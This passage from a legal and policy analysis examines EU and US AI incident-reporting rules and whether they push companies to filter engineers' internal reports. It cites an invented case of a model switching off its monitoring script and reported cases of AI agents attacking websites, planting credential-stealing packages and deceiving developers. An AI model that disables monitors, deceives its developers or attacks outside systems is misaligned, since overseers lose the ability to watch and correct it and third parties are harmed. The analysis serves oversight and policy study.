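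After the first report, the company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of the resolution, it must submit a final report that covers all nine items. It must keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. Samwald and colleagues justify this much record-keeping by arguing that the relevant information is often scattered and that staff may have lost or overwritten it by the time a company learns of an incident. They therefore want companies to start documenting before anything serious happens.

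Under the Code, a near miss alone does not require a company to file a report. But the company has to consider near misses when identifying a model's risks, and to reassess its safety framework if they suggest that those risks have become unacceptable, so it needs some record of them. It is debatable whether the red-teamer's ticket describes a near miss, since a disabled monitor on a dummy server could hardly have hurt anyone.

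At least one developer has filed an incident report with the Commission. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent one about DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Between May 11 and July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had used the site to leave results and hints for one another. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Regnier declined to say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't check whether it met the deadlines. It is also unclear whether OpenAI thought it had to report or simply thought it wise. The company told a European authority about an incident with no reported injuries, but no report to California is publicly known.

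### The measure on risk culture

The Code also deals directly with how staff raise concerns. Under Measure 8.3, signatories must "promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate steps so that the people responsible for managing systemic risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. The measure gives seven examples of indicators of such a culture:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
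2. Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
3. The people who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to give an unbiased view.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately.
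6. The company informs workers every year about its whistleblower policy and makes the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe.

The fourth and fifth come closest to addressing candor in ordinary internal flags, and researchers could use them to measure that candor. The seventh covers only information that reaches the authorities, so it would not apply to a manager who sidelined the red-teamer over a blunt chat message.

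Because these are examples, a company doesn't have to meet any particular one. The AI Office could not find a company in breach merely because it never ran a survey. Meeting all seven doesn't automatically satisfy Measure 8.3 either. By contrast, the Code presumes that a company has fulfilled Measure 8.1, on assigning responsibility for risk, if it follows a list of specific arrangements.

Enforcement is weaker still because the Code is not the law. Article 55 does not mention culture, so the Commission would have to argue that a poor culture kept the company from assessing risks or tracking incidents properly. That would be easier if a survey had shown that staff were afraid to report and managers had ignored it. A cautious lawyer might notice that the company can avoid creating this evidence, without breaking any rule, by not running the survey.

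### What the Commission can demand

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first binding requests for information, which the AI Office sent on August 29. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

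Such a request can cover documentation and any other information needed to show compliance with Article 55. Cal OES has no such power. Nobody has yet tested how far the European power extends into tickets and chat, but the message in which an engineer first mentioned an incident would seem plainly relevant to whether the company kept track of it. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

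If documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. Under the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), it can ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, had argued that the Act gives no such power over models, but the Commission kept it in the final text.

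PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Regnier told journalists on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

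The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years in total. A company that deleted its incident records as soon as the Code allowed could therefore still face a case about those incidents.

### Who can see the information

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover everything that authorities obtain under Article 55, including trade secrets. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists what officials should protect, such as intellectual property, confidential business information and national security. Article 78 also limits what the AI Office may ask for. According to CCIA Europe, the office may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for its work, and a company could cite this limit if officials asked for months of raw chats.

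Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes this arrangement as too favorable to companies, on the grounds that regulators have to meet a high and undefined standard while a company can often block access merely by asserting confidentiality. The procedural rules of July 2026 partly address this criticism. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document, and can treat the document as non-confidential if the company doesn't. But this provision applies to documents the Commission already holds, and does not define what "strictly necessary" means when the Commission first requests them.

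Nothing in Article 55, Commitment 9 or the procedural rules stops the Commission from fining a company on the basis of its own report, even if the report is confidential. The Code includes a recital in which signatories recognize that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing". A company could cite this to argue that filing a report does not prove a violation, but the recital would not help if the report showed that staff had known about the problem for months and done nothing.

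### Protection for whistleblowers

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive applies to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects workers who report through internal channels or to an authority, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. It requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel. Samwald and colleagues specify that Measure 8.3 does not change any of these obligations.

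The directive covers more people than SB 53's specific protections, which are limited to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An infrastructure engineer or a contractor who reported a breach could qualify. But the directive protects reports of breaches, and most internal flags don't describe one. An engineer who reports that a model shut down the monitor is describing the model's behavior. The report would describe a breach if it said that the lab knew its model had caused an incident and wasn't telling the AI Office.

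The directive is also limited by location because it takes effect through the national laws of EU member states. A red-teamer employed in San Francisco probably could not rely on it, even if her report was about a model sold in Europe.

When the Commission published the Code, the chairs of the chapter called whistleblower protection a gap. They recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel, with anonymous communication and the same rights people have when they report to national authorities, including fixed response times. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports, which can make it easier to contact the regulator but can't extend the legal protection of the people who use it.

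### In-house lawyers and the Akzo Nobel ruling

Because the lawyer in the monitor example works for the company, the resulting memo may not be privileged before the European Commission, although it very likely would be in an American court.

The reason is a competition case that began in 2003, when Commission officials searched the British premises of Akzo Nobel, a chemicals company, and its subsidiary Akcros for evidence of anti-competitive practices. They copied two emails between the managing director and a member of Akzo's legal department, who belonged to the Dutch bar. The companies claimed privilege, the Commission rejected the claim, and the case went to the EU's highest court.

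The companies lost in 2010 because privilege in these investigations requires an independent lawyer, meaning one the client does not employ (Court of Justice of the European Union, *In the field of competition law, internal company communications with in-house lawyers*, 2010). The judges reasoned that an employed lawyer can't ignore the employer's commercial strategy, whatever the professional rules require. They also found no clear trend among member states toward protecting in-house advice.

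No court has extended this ruling to the AI Act. The Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran writes in *EU Legal Professional Privilege and In-house Lawyers* that the position under the Act has "yet to be confirmed", but it expects the Commission to apply the same rule and the dispute to reach the EU courts. A policy brief of November 2025 argued against protecting in-house communications in competition cases, though it gave only its authors' views. The procedural rules for AI Act cases do not mention lawyer-client privilege, but they draw a similar line over who may see the unredacted case file. Only outside lawyers and experts may see it, never the company's own employees.

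A company has a respectable argument that the secrecy of legal advice should cover in-house lawyers, but it would be unwise to count on winning. In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* (2022), the Court of Justice based that secrecy on the right to privacy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Goodwin's *Antitrust and Regulatory Shorts* (2025) suggests that this may be a reason to reconsider the exclusion of in-house lawyers. But the case concerned outside lawyers and, as Baker McKenzie's *European Union Competition Investigations* notes, did not deal with in-house lawyers.

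Under the 2022 ruling, EU privilege covers outside lawyers' legal advice in general, not only advice for defending a case. A later judgment from the same court extends this to every area of law. Advice on Article 55 from an outside lawyer qualified in the EU is therefore very probably privileged. It remains uncertain whether privilege also covers advice from lawyers qualified only elsewhere, which matters for developers that usually use American law firms.

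The red-teamer's ticket was very likely never privileged, and EU privilege does not protect an existing document just because the company later discusses it with an outside lawyer. The ruling matters for what the company writes next. Baker McKenzie advises companies that in-house advice on EU competition law should be "drafted carefully or given orally", and warns that even notes of interviews with employees may not be protected. If AI developers follow similar advice, their files could contain the ticket about an incident but not the reasons for deciding not to report it.

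### More writing than in California, and what protects it

The EU requires companies to document considerably more than California does. A California incident report needs four items and can be a short statement. A signatory of the Code has to reconstruct the chain of events, analyze the root cause, look for related near misses, send updates every four weeks and keep the file for at least five years.

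The EU requires labs to write more than California does, without clearly protecting them better. Both keep reports confidential, but neither bars the use of a report against the lab that filed it. The Commission can also demand further documents, while Cal OES cannot, and an in-house lawyer's notes on the incident are probably less protected from disclosure under EU rules than in California.

Someone who sues a developer in California could also request, in discovery, the root cause analysis it prepared for the AI Office. Attorney-client privilege would probably not cover the analysis if engineers wrote it to satisfy the Code rather than to get legal advice. Article 78 restricts what European officials may disclose, but gives the company no obvious ground for withholding its own copy from an American court.

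## The argument that reporting duties will make lawyers filter internal reports

The case for expecting legal filtering has four steps:

1. A legal deadline runs from the moment a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so an internal flag becomes evidence of when the company knew.
2. Regulators, people suing the company and investors can all get hold of that evidence.
3. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to control what staff write and where they write it.
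4. Staff notice this and write less.

Several writers have made parts of this argument about AI. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI harms. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor argues that companies may have to hand over their written records of such harms in litigation, so the companies that understand failures best are also the most reluctant to document them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, warn that firms may deliberately document less if they fear litigation, which would make reporting requirements less useful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, predicts that companies will suppress findings about what went wrong.

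These arguments are all extrapolated from other fields. Wei and Heim rely on research into cybersecurity breaches, the insurance paper cites cyber insurance and says there is "no reason to think AI will be immune", and McGregor reasons from product liability law.

### Does a flag become evidence of what the company knew?

The date of an internal flag has legal effect if the flag describes a reportable event. In the invented case of the model that stopped a monitoring script, the time stamp on the red-teamer's ticket could start New York's 72-hour deadline. It is less closely tied to California's deadline, because California's law does not define "discovering". Most flags describe nothing reportable, so their dates have no legal effect under either law.

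However, candid tickets were risky in lawsuits long before these laws. McGregor's argument doesn't depend on a reporting duty, because the cause he names is liability for harm. His main example is a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* even lists disclosure mandates among the remedies.

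A ticket usually becomes a legal problem only after someone has been harmed, but a reporting duty can make it one even if nobody was hurt, because the date on the ticket can help prove that a report was late. This could happen under SB 53's category for models that deceive their developer. The same time stamps can also help the company by showing that it met its deadline, for example if the ticket reached an executive within two days and the report went out on day nine.

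### Who can get hold of it?

California's Attorney General can subpoena records, the European Commission can demand them, and a plaintiff can request them in discovery. Investors have no general right to read tickets, but they can sue over statements that a company knew were false. If a developer assured investors that its monitoring worked while its red team was reporting that models switched it off, the red team's tickets would be central to the case.

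Filing a report doesn't by itself disclose any of this, since a report to California can leave out the tickets. Officials can also investigate without a report. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI even though no report to California about its agents is publicly known.

Officials can learn from a report which files to ask for. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than companies that cooperate less. If a company has no duty to report an incident and nobody outside knows about it, a lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose it.

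### Why would lawyers want control?

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an incident because they want to limit liability, and the findings then don't reach people who could prevent the next incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that companies may also write less when they don't know what liability a document creates. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the fear of exposing intellectual property, but its example is the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which is very different from internal reporting at an AI lab.

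Lawyers also have reasons to want plain reports. They can't report an incident on time if nobody has told them about it, and they can't safely approve a public statement about risk if internal tickets contradict it. A lawyer who helps hide evidence may be disbarred, and American courts don't extend attorney-client privilege to communications made to further a crime or fraud. So a careful lawyer would want to hear about failures early and accurately, but might still prefer a phone call to a ticket that many people can read.

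McGregor's advice comes close to this. He recommends that companies collect information about incidents and have in-house lawyers translate it into engineering requirements without increasing liability. In the monitor case, "the model killed the monitor and it looks deliberate" might become "run the monitor under an account the model cannot control". Engineers could fix the problem from the second version, but the next red-teamer wouldn't learn from it that a model had done this. McGregor wants companies to learn more from incidents, and he favors a blameless safety culture. Whether his method amounts to legal filtering depends on whether the original ticket stays where engineers can find it.

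### Do staff write less?

This step has the least support. Wei and Heim cite studies from other fields that found people kept quiet because they feared being identified and punished. Wei and Heim say this fear also affects internal reporting when a government requires non-anonymous reports further up the reporting chain. But neither California nor the EU Code of Practice requires a company to name the employee who noticed a failure, so it is doubtful how far the finding applies to AI labs.

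Red-teamers also have good reasons to write up the failures they find, because finding them is their job and engineers are unlikely to fix a problem that nobody has described to them. Many red-teamers would probably not think about lawsuits unless someone told them to, as Google did when it trained employees to communicate carefully.

Filtering doesn't require staff to become cautious, though. Lawyers can reword, restrict or reclassify tickets that staff write as freely as before.

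### Forms that filtering can take

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path to a public incident database as a funnel. An event reaches the database only if someone detects a harm, recognizes it as an AI failure, records it and passes the record on, and if the event fits the database's definition. An internal flag goes through similar stages on its way to a regulator, and a company can lose information at each stage.

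| Form of filtering | What it could look like in the monitor case | Legal wording that leaves room for it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing less | The company stops checking logs from routine tasks | A summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk (SB 53) |
| Softened wording | The ticket says that the monitor "stopped" | "Deceptive techniques" (SB 53) |
| Talk instead of text | The team goes through the log by phone | "Discovering" an incident (SB 53) |
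| Routing through counsel | Engineers send their analysis only to a lawyer | "The reasons the incident qualifies" (SB 53) |
| Delayed classification | The ticket stays "under review" for a month | A "determination" that an incident occurred (New York) |
| Narrow reading | Counsel treats every test as exempt | An evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" (SB 53) |

Softened wording helps a company most where the law depends on interpretation, as SB 53's deception category does. It helps less under New York's reasonable-belief test, which depends on the facts the company has learned, however mildly an employee describes them.

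Labs can more easily replace written reports with conversation in California than in Europe. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, developers must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but the act has no such rule for tickets or incident files. In Europe, a company that kept no record of a serious incident could break its duty to document it.

A company has a legitimate reason to have a lawyer direct the investigation, because its report to California must explain why the event qualifies, which is a legal question. But an analysis that engineers prepare for that lawyer may then be privileged. Companies also use this method in cybersecurity breach investigations.

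A company can delay a report most easily when the deadline depends on a conclusion. For high-risk AI systems in the EU, the reporting period starts once the provider is aware of a potential serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A company that avoids looking for the cause can claim that it hasn't established a link. The "reasonable likelihood" standard limits this tactic, and a company can't easily justify waiting for a full analysis because the first report may be incomplete. The Code of Practice has similar wording for general-purpose models.

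Besides reading SB 53's evaluation exemption generously after an incident, a company's lawyers could prepare to claim it before testing starts. They could ask for every test plan to state that the evaluation is meant to elicit unsafe behavior of any kind, including attempts to evade monitoring. If a model then switched off a monitor during a server test, the company would have documents to support its claim to the exemption. A court might well look past the stated purpose of the test, since under the act courts should construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". No developer is publicly known to have written its test plans this way.

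### Evidence of narrow readings

Companies in other industries have taken advantage of unclear reporting rules. Wei and Heim write that when it was unclear which safety-defect documents American carmakers had to give the government, the carmakers denied that defects existed, answered requests confusingly, and claimed that problems were unrelated to safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for the same defects that investigators had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole.

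These cases support the prediction that lawyers will read definitions narrowly. They provide less evidence about whether engineers' own reports changed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the Legislature cited when it passed SB 53, notes evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. But people can fail to file those reports because they are busy or unsure of the cause, without any lawyer being involved.

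In one suggestive AI case, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion but apparently not about an incident in May 2026. In that incident, its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. "Harm to property" in the EU definition seems to mean physical property, so on a strict reading neither incident would count. The Commission's guidelines do cover serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding.

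OpenAI therefore reported one incident that it could have argued was exempt and apparently left out another. It has not publicly explained why, and there is no sign that lawyers changed any internal flag about RubyGems.

### Rewarding weak assessments

A company can also avoid awkward records by looking less hard for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it, companies have an incentive to skip the assessment or do it badly. The warning applies to the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send Cal OES. LawAI notes that a developer can limit what the office learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

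Suppose one developer spends two months testing how its staff use an unreleased model and finds three ways the model could evade oversight. Another spends an afternoon on the question and finds none. The first has to summarize an assessment that found three problems, while the second can honestly report that it found none. An official who saw only the conclusions might worry more about the more careful developer.

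The incentive has limits. A developer would violate SB 53 if it skipped an assessment of internal use that it had promised in its published framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The EU is stricter because Article 55 requires adversarial testing. Developers also have a commercial reason to test, since customers won't pay for an agent that keeps disabling their systems.

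SB 53's incident reports don't depend on a formal assessment, so this worry applies to them only indirectly. But a developer that rarely examines its logs will discover fewer deceptive models, which LawAI calls willful blindness.

### What a damaging document could cost

A rough calculation with invented figures shows when a company that cared only about money would prefer to have no record. Suppose the monitor failure is reportable in California and has a 2 percent chance of later leading to a large civil suit. The company would lose $300 million in that suit without a ticket, and a frank ticket would add $200 million to the loss by showing that the company knew about the problem. Assume also that without a ticket, the company files no report and always pays the maximum $1 million fine. This assumption makes the law look stronger than it is, because the Attorney General would first have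 to find out about the failure.

The ticket has an expected cost of 2 percent of $200 million, or $4 million. Having no record costs $1 million, so the company is $3 million better off without the ticket. The two options would cost the same if the chance of a suit were 0.5 percent, or 0.1 percent if the ticket added $1 billion instead of $200 million.

When an employee flags an ordinary problem that isn't reportable, there is no fine, and the advantage of having no record grows to $4 million. The incentive to avoid a record therefore comes mostly from civil liability. The fine slightly reduces that incentive, and the reporting duty makes a record more expensive only if filing a report leads to a suit or penalty that the company would otherwise have avoided.

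Concealment is also risky. Automated logs may survive, and former employees can testify about what they said on the phone. Courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence it had to preserve, although that rule doesn't apply to a ticket that nobody wrote. If there is a one-in-four chance that the other side proves the company deliberately kept the failure off the record, and that proof adds $400 million to the damages, the expected cost of having no record rises by $2 million, to $3 million. That is still less than the ticket's expected cost of $4 million. The chance of exposure would have to be above 37.5 percent for writing the ticket to have the lower expected cost.

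The calculation so far assumes that the engineers fix the problem either way. If they are less likely to fix it without a ticket, the chance of a suit might rise from 2 to 3 percent. The original $300 million then affects the calculation too, because the company is more likely to lose it.

| What the company counts | Frank ticket and report | No record and no report |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket's effect in court, and the fine | $4 million | $1 million |
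| The same, plus possible exposure of the concealment | $4 million | $3 million |
| All damages, with the failure less likely to be fixed | $10 million | $13 million |

Now the company should want the ticket, which is cheaper if going without it raises the chance of a suit from 2 percent to more than 2.25 percent. Lawfare argues generally that the prospect of large judgments or settlements pushes companies toward safer practices. The last row shows how that could work, since the same lawsuit that makes a frank ticket expensive also makes it expensive to leave the failure unfixed.

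But the team could discuss the log by phone and still fix the monitor. The chance of a suit would then stay at 2 percent and, counting all damages, the cost would be $9 million with no record, compared with $10 million with the ticket. On these figures, a company has little financial reason to suppress a problem altogether, but some reason to fix it without leaving a frank account. Later red-teamers, other developers and regulators lose out, but the company's calculation doesn't include their losses.

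A formal model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) is more favorable to reporting laws. In the model, the added pressure on a company is the probability that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form, multiplied by the scale of the enforcement that would follow. Whenever this pressure is above zero, the company puts more effort into preventing harm, unless it is already doing the maximum. If filtering cut the probability from 80 to 20 percent, the added pressure would fall by three quarters. The paper includes the caveat that a reporting duty contributes little if its scope is narrow or incidents are under-reported. But its formula takes the probability as given, whereas the filtering argument is that companies can lower it themselves.

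European fines could change the calculation for failures that hurt someone in Europe. A fine of 3% of a $20 billion turnover would be $600 million, so even a 1-in-600 chance of that fine would offset the $1 million the company saved by using the phone.

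## The arguments that reporting duties will help, or will change little

Most employees who flag a model failure follow their company's usual routine. Companies seldom weigh the drawbacks of a frank ticket against those of a phone call each time, although the calculation above assumes they do. People who expect reporting duties to help mostly expect them to improve the routine.

### A deadline needs someone to meet it

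To report an incident within 15 days, a company needs someone to notice it, someone to judge how serious it is, and a named person responsible for filing. The compliance-capacity argument is that companies without these arrangements will have to build them, and will then also use them to handle flags about problems far below the legal threshold for reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that if the law punished negligent or deliberate misreporting, developers would have a strong incentive to set up internal processes for reporting properly.

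The argument is stronger for short deadlines. In the case of the model that stopped a monitoring script, suppose the safety team goes through its queue once a week, the lawyer takes three days and the executive takes four. The total would be at most 14 days, so California's 15-day deadline wouldn't force the company to change anything. New York's 72 hours could run out before anyone opened the ticket. To meet that deadline, the company would need someone to check new tickets every day, including weekends, and someone on call to decide. California may shorten its deadline to 48 hours, as a state panel recommended in November 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But a shorter deadline also brings the lawyer in sooner, perhaps before the engineers have written down what they found.

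It is hard to tell whether labs lacked these arrangements before the laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI now has a public document explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules, which fits the argument. But OpenAI had already told the institute that it had formal response plans and had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. The laws may therefore have led OpenAI mainly to describe a process it already had.

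The Chinese developers in the same index offer only weak evidence that reporting duties help. Chinese rules from 2023 already required them to report certain unlawful content to the authorities, and Z.ai, the company with a named incident commander, said it had also run a live emergency drill within the past year. But those rules weren't about catastrophic risk, Z.ai didn't say they were the reason for its arrangements, and the index describes nothing similar at DeepSeek or Alibaba, which operate under the same rules.

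### A legal reason to insist

A safety lead who wants to delay a release has to persuade an executive that the risk is real. If the law requires the lab to report incidents, she can also ask who will sign a note saying that the event isn't reportable. The executive may still overrule her, but then has to take responsibility for a legal judgment as well as a technical one.

Competition makes a reporting duty more valuable. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without the law, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Kolt and colleagues similarly expect developers to hesitate to report if their rivals might not. A duty that applies to every large developer makes it harder for an executive to argue that candor puts the company at a disadvantage.

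Anthropic's endorsement also supports the skeptics' case, because Anthropic says in it that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other developers already follow. If so, the law's main effect might be to stop companies from abandoning those practices later. That would be worth something, but a survey of staff in the law's first year probably wouldn't detect it.

SB 53's supporters have mostly had aims other than improving internal reporting. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, the reporting mechanism exists so that severe or high-risk events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. Better internal reporting would serve both aims, but neither source shows that a duty to report to the state makes staff more open with one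 another.

### Colleagues who could go to the authorities

In the invented calculation, the company did better without a ticket unless the chance of exposure was above 37.5 percent. That chance depends on how many people know. If *n* people know about a cover-up and each would independently report it with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Forty people could read the red-teamer's chat message, so the chance passes 37.5 percent once each is about 1.2 percent likely to report. If only five people know, each has to be about 9 percent likely to report.

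The real threshold would be higher, since colleagues influence one another and a tip to the Attorney General is not proof in a civil suit. But the formula shows why it is risky to suppress a flag that many people have read, and why a company that wanted to hide failures would let fewer people read the next flag, for example by moving the discussion into a restricted thread.

SB 53's specific protections cover only a small group of employees. The state panel wants to add contractors and former employees.

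Developers have objected to stronger reporting laws. In 2024 Anthropic complained that SB 1047, an earlier California bill, set overly short deadlines for incident reports and had whistleblower protections so broad that people could abuse them, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed that bill, and Anthropic supported SB 53, which is milder on both points. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave a different reason for the company's earlier doubts in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, saying that the precise tests in SB 1047 would have been too rigid and soon out of date.

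### Directors who ignore red flags

Shareholders can put pressure on the board. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue its directors on the company's behalf for failing in their duties, and one line of cases deals with directors who fail to watch for wrongdoing.

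This line of cases takes its name from *In re Caremark* (1996), which concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting important information to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court described two ways to breach this duty. Directors may utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or they may set one up and then consciously ignore the information they get from it. The shareholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. A director who acted in bad faith may have to pay personally, and the company can't waive that liability in advance.

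Most of these suits fail. One exception is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had repeatedly received positive tests for listeria, but the board had no food safety committee and no process that required managers to pass such results on. The court let the case proceed. In 2021 a Delaware judge also allowed a suit over the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which had killed 346 people, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, another Delaware judge held that officers have a similar duty within their own areas, so a general counsel or head of safety could also face a claim.

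Reporting laws could strengthen such a claim because Delaware judges treat breaking the law differently from taking a bad business risk. In 2009 a judge dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages, largely because those warnings concerned business risk. Without a reporting law, directors who disregarded flags about deceptive models could more easily say they had made a judgment about risk. That excuse would be weaker if they knew the company was missing legal deadlines. SB 53 also makes them more likely to know, because covered employees' anonymous reports have to reach the directors every quarter.

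The leading cases concern industries such as food, aircraft and health care, so it is unclear how a judge would treat the board of an AI developer. Shareholders would also need to show that the company had suffered a loss, and a $1 million fine would hardly justify the lawsuit, though a costly incident would.

Having a reporting system doesn't guarantee candid reports. If the system sends the board mild summaries, the directors are fairly safe from liability, because they can't consciously ignore a blunt ticket they never see. A 2025 change to Delaware law also limits the records shareholders can usually inspect before suing, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes. That gives lawyers more reason to worry about the wording of board summaries than about tickets.

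### Paperwork without candor

A compliance system can work as its designers intended and still lose the important part of an employee's report. Suppose a company replaces its free-text tickets with a form that asks whether anyone was hurt, whether the model was in an evaluation, and whether anyone outside the company was affected. A red-teamer who thinks the model's behavior looks deliberate has nowhere on the form to say so. The red-teamer answers no, yes and no, the form classifies the event as not reportable, and the company has a record showing that it made the decision within an hour.

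Kolt and colleagues share the worry that a duty to disclose test results could discourage rigorous testing. Disclosure can also expose a company to lawsuits, so they suggest safe harbors, which would protect it from liability arising from its reports. SB 53 does not include a safe harbor of this kind.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary and confidential federal reporting hub, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but doesn't enforce them. The hub's forms would require as little information as possible, so that companies would be less afraid of leaks. Employees who reported credible threats would be protected from retaliation. These arguments support incident reporting, but they only partly support laws that make reporting compulsory and let the Attorney General sue over what a report contains.

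### Why little might change

Most state triggers require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so most flags fall far short of them. State officials' view of the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that even serious incidents may not qualify. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover incidents, disclosed later, in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organizations' live systems. If breaking into another company's systems doesn't require a report, a stopped monitor on a dummy server probably doesn't either, although it might fall under SB 53's category for deceptive models.

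San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that California lawmakers weakened a provision on hacking so that companies would have to report hacking only when it caused physical harm. New York's bill at the time also covered hacking that could have led to serious harm, but New York later adopted California's definition. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

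OpenAI's position has shifted. In an August 2025 letter, it warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety" (OpenAI (2025)). Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. In a passage quoted by PYMNTS, he argued that the EU Code of Practice already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. If that is right, SB 53 adds little for companies that signed the Code. But the argument is only partly right about incidents, because the EU has no category for a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone.

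A year later, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It would have had less reason to ask for rules on training and evaluation if it thought the law already covered them adequately. But the company was under heavy criticism at the time, and the request may have been as much a response to that criticism as a judgment about the law.

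The argument from narrow scope is weaker in Europe, where companies that signed the Code have to document serious incidents in more detail and take near misses into account.

### Pressures that don't depend on reporting laws

In the invented calculation, the main reason to avoid writing a frank ticket is the risk of civil lawsuits, which don't depend on a reporting duty. Some lawsuits by the state don't depend on one either. In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. According to CalMatters, the suit seeks to hold the company responsible for the attacks themselves, not for failing to report them.

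Trade secrets also make companies cautious, because an account of how a model got around its monitor may reveal how the company trained or deployed the model. Kolt and colleagues list trade secrets among developers' reasons for hesitating to report, along with the risk to their reputation.

A planned share offering could matter more than either. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company over a materially misleading statement in the document registering its shares for sale, generally without proving that the company meant to mislead them. A blunt internal ticket could contradict that document, so lawyers preparing an offering would want staff to write carefully even if California repealed SB 53.

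Leak investigations affect staff more directly. OpenAI has dismissed researchers over alleged leaks, and employees who worry about being suspected may avoid opening or commenting on sensitive tickets.

All of these pressures can make internal flags shorter, vaguer or harder to find, which is also what the filtering argument predicts. If red-teamers write more guardedly in 2027, the timing alone won't show that a reporting law caused it.

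### A narrow duty with an unclear edge

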